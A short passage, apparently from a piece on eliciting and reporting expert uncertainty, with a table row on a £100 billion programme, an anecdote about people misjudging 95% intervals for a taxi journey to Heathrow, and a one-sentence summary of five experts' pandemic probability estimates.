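| Effect on the decision | The £100 billion programme pays for itself on the answers of A, B and C, but not on those of D and E |

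The note about the 95% interval is there because people don't seem to judge such intervals reliably. O'Hagan asked people on a training course for an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey to Heathrow. The average first answer was about 90 minutes, whether they had to be 95% confident or "almost sure" that the journey would take less time.

A newspaper with room for only one sentence could print: "Five experts put the chance of such a pandemic by 2050 at anywhere from less than 1 in a million to 100,000 in a million, with a middle answer of 1,000 in a million."
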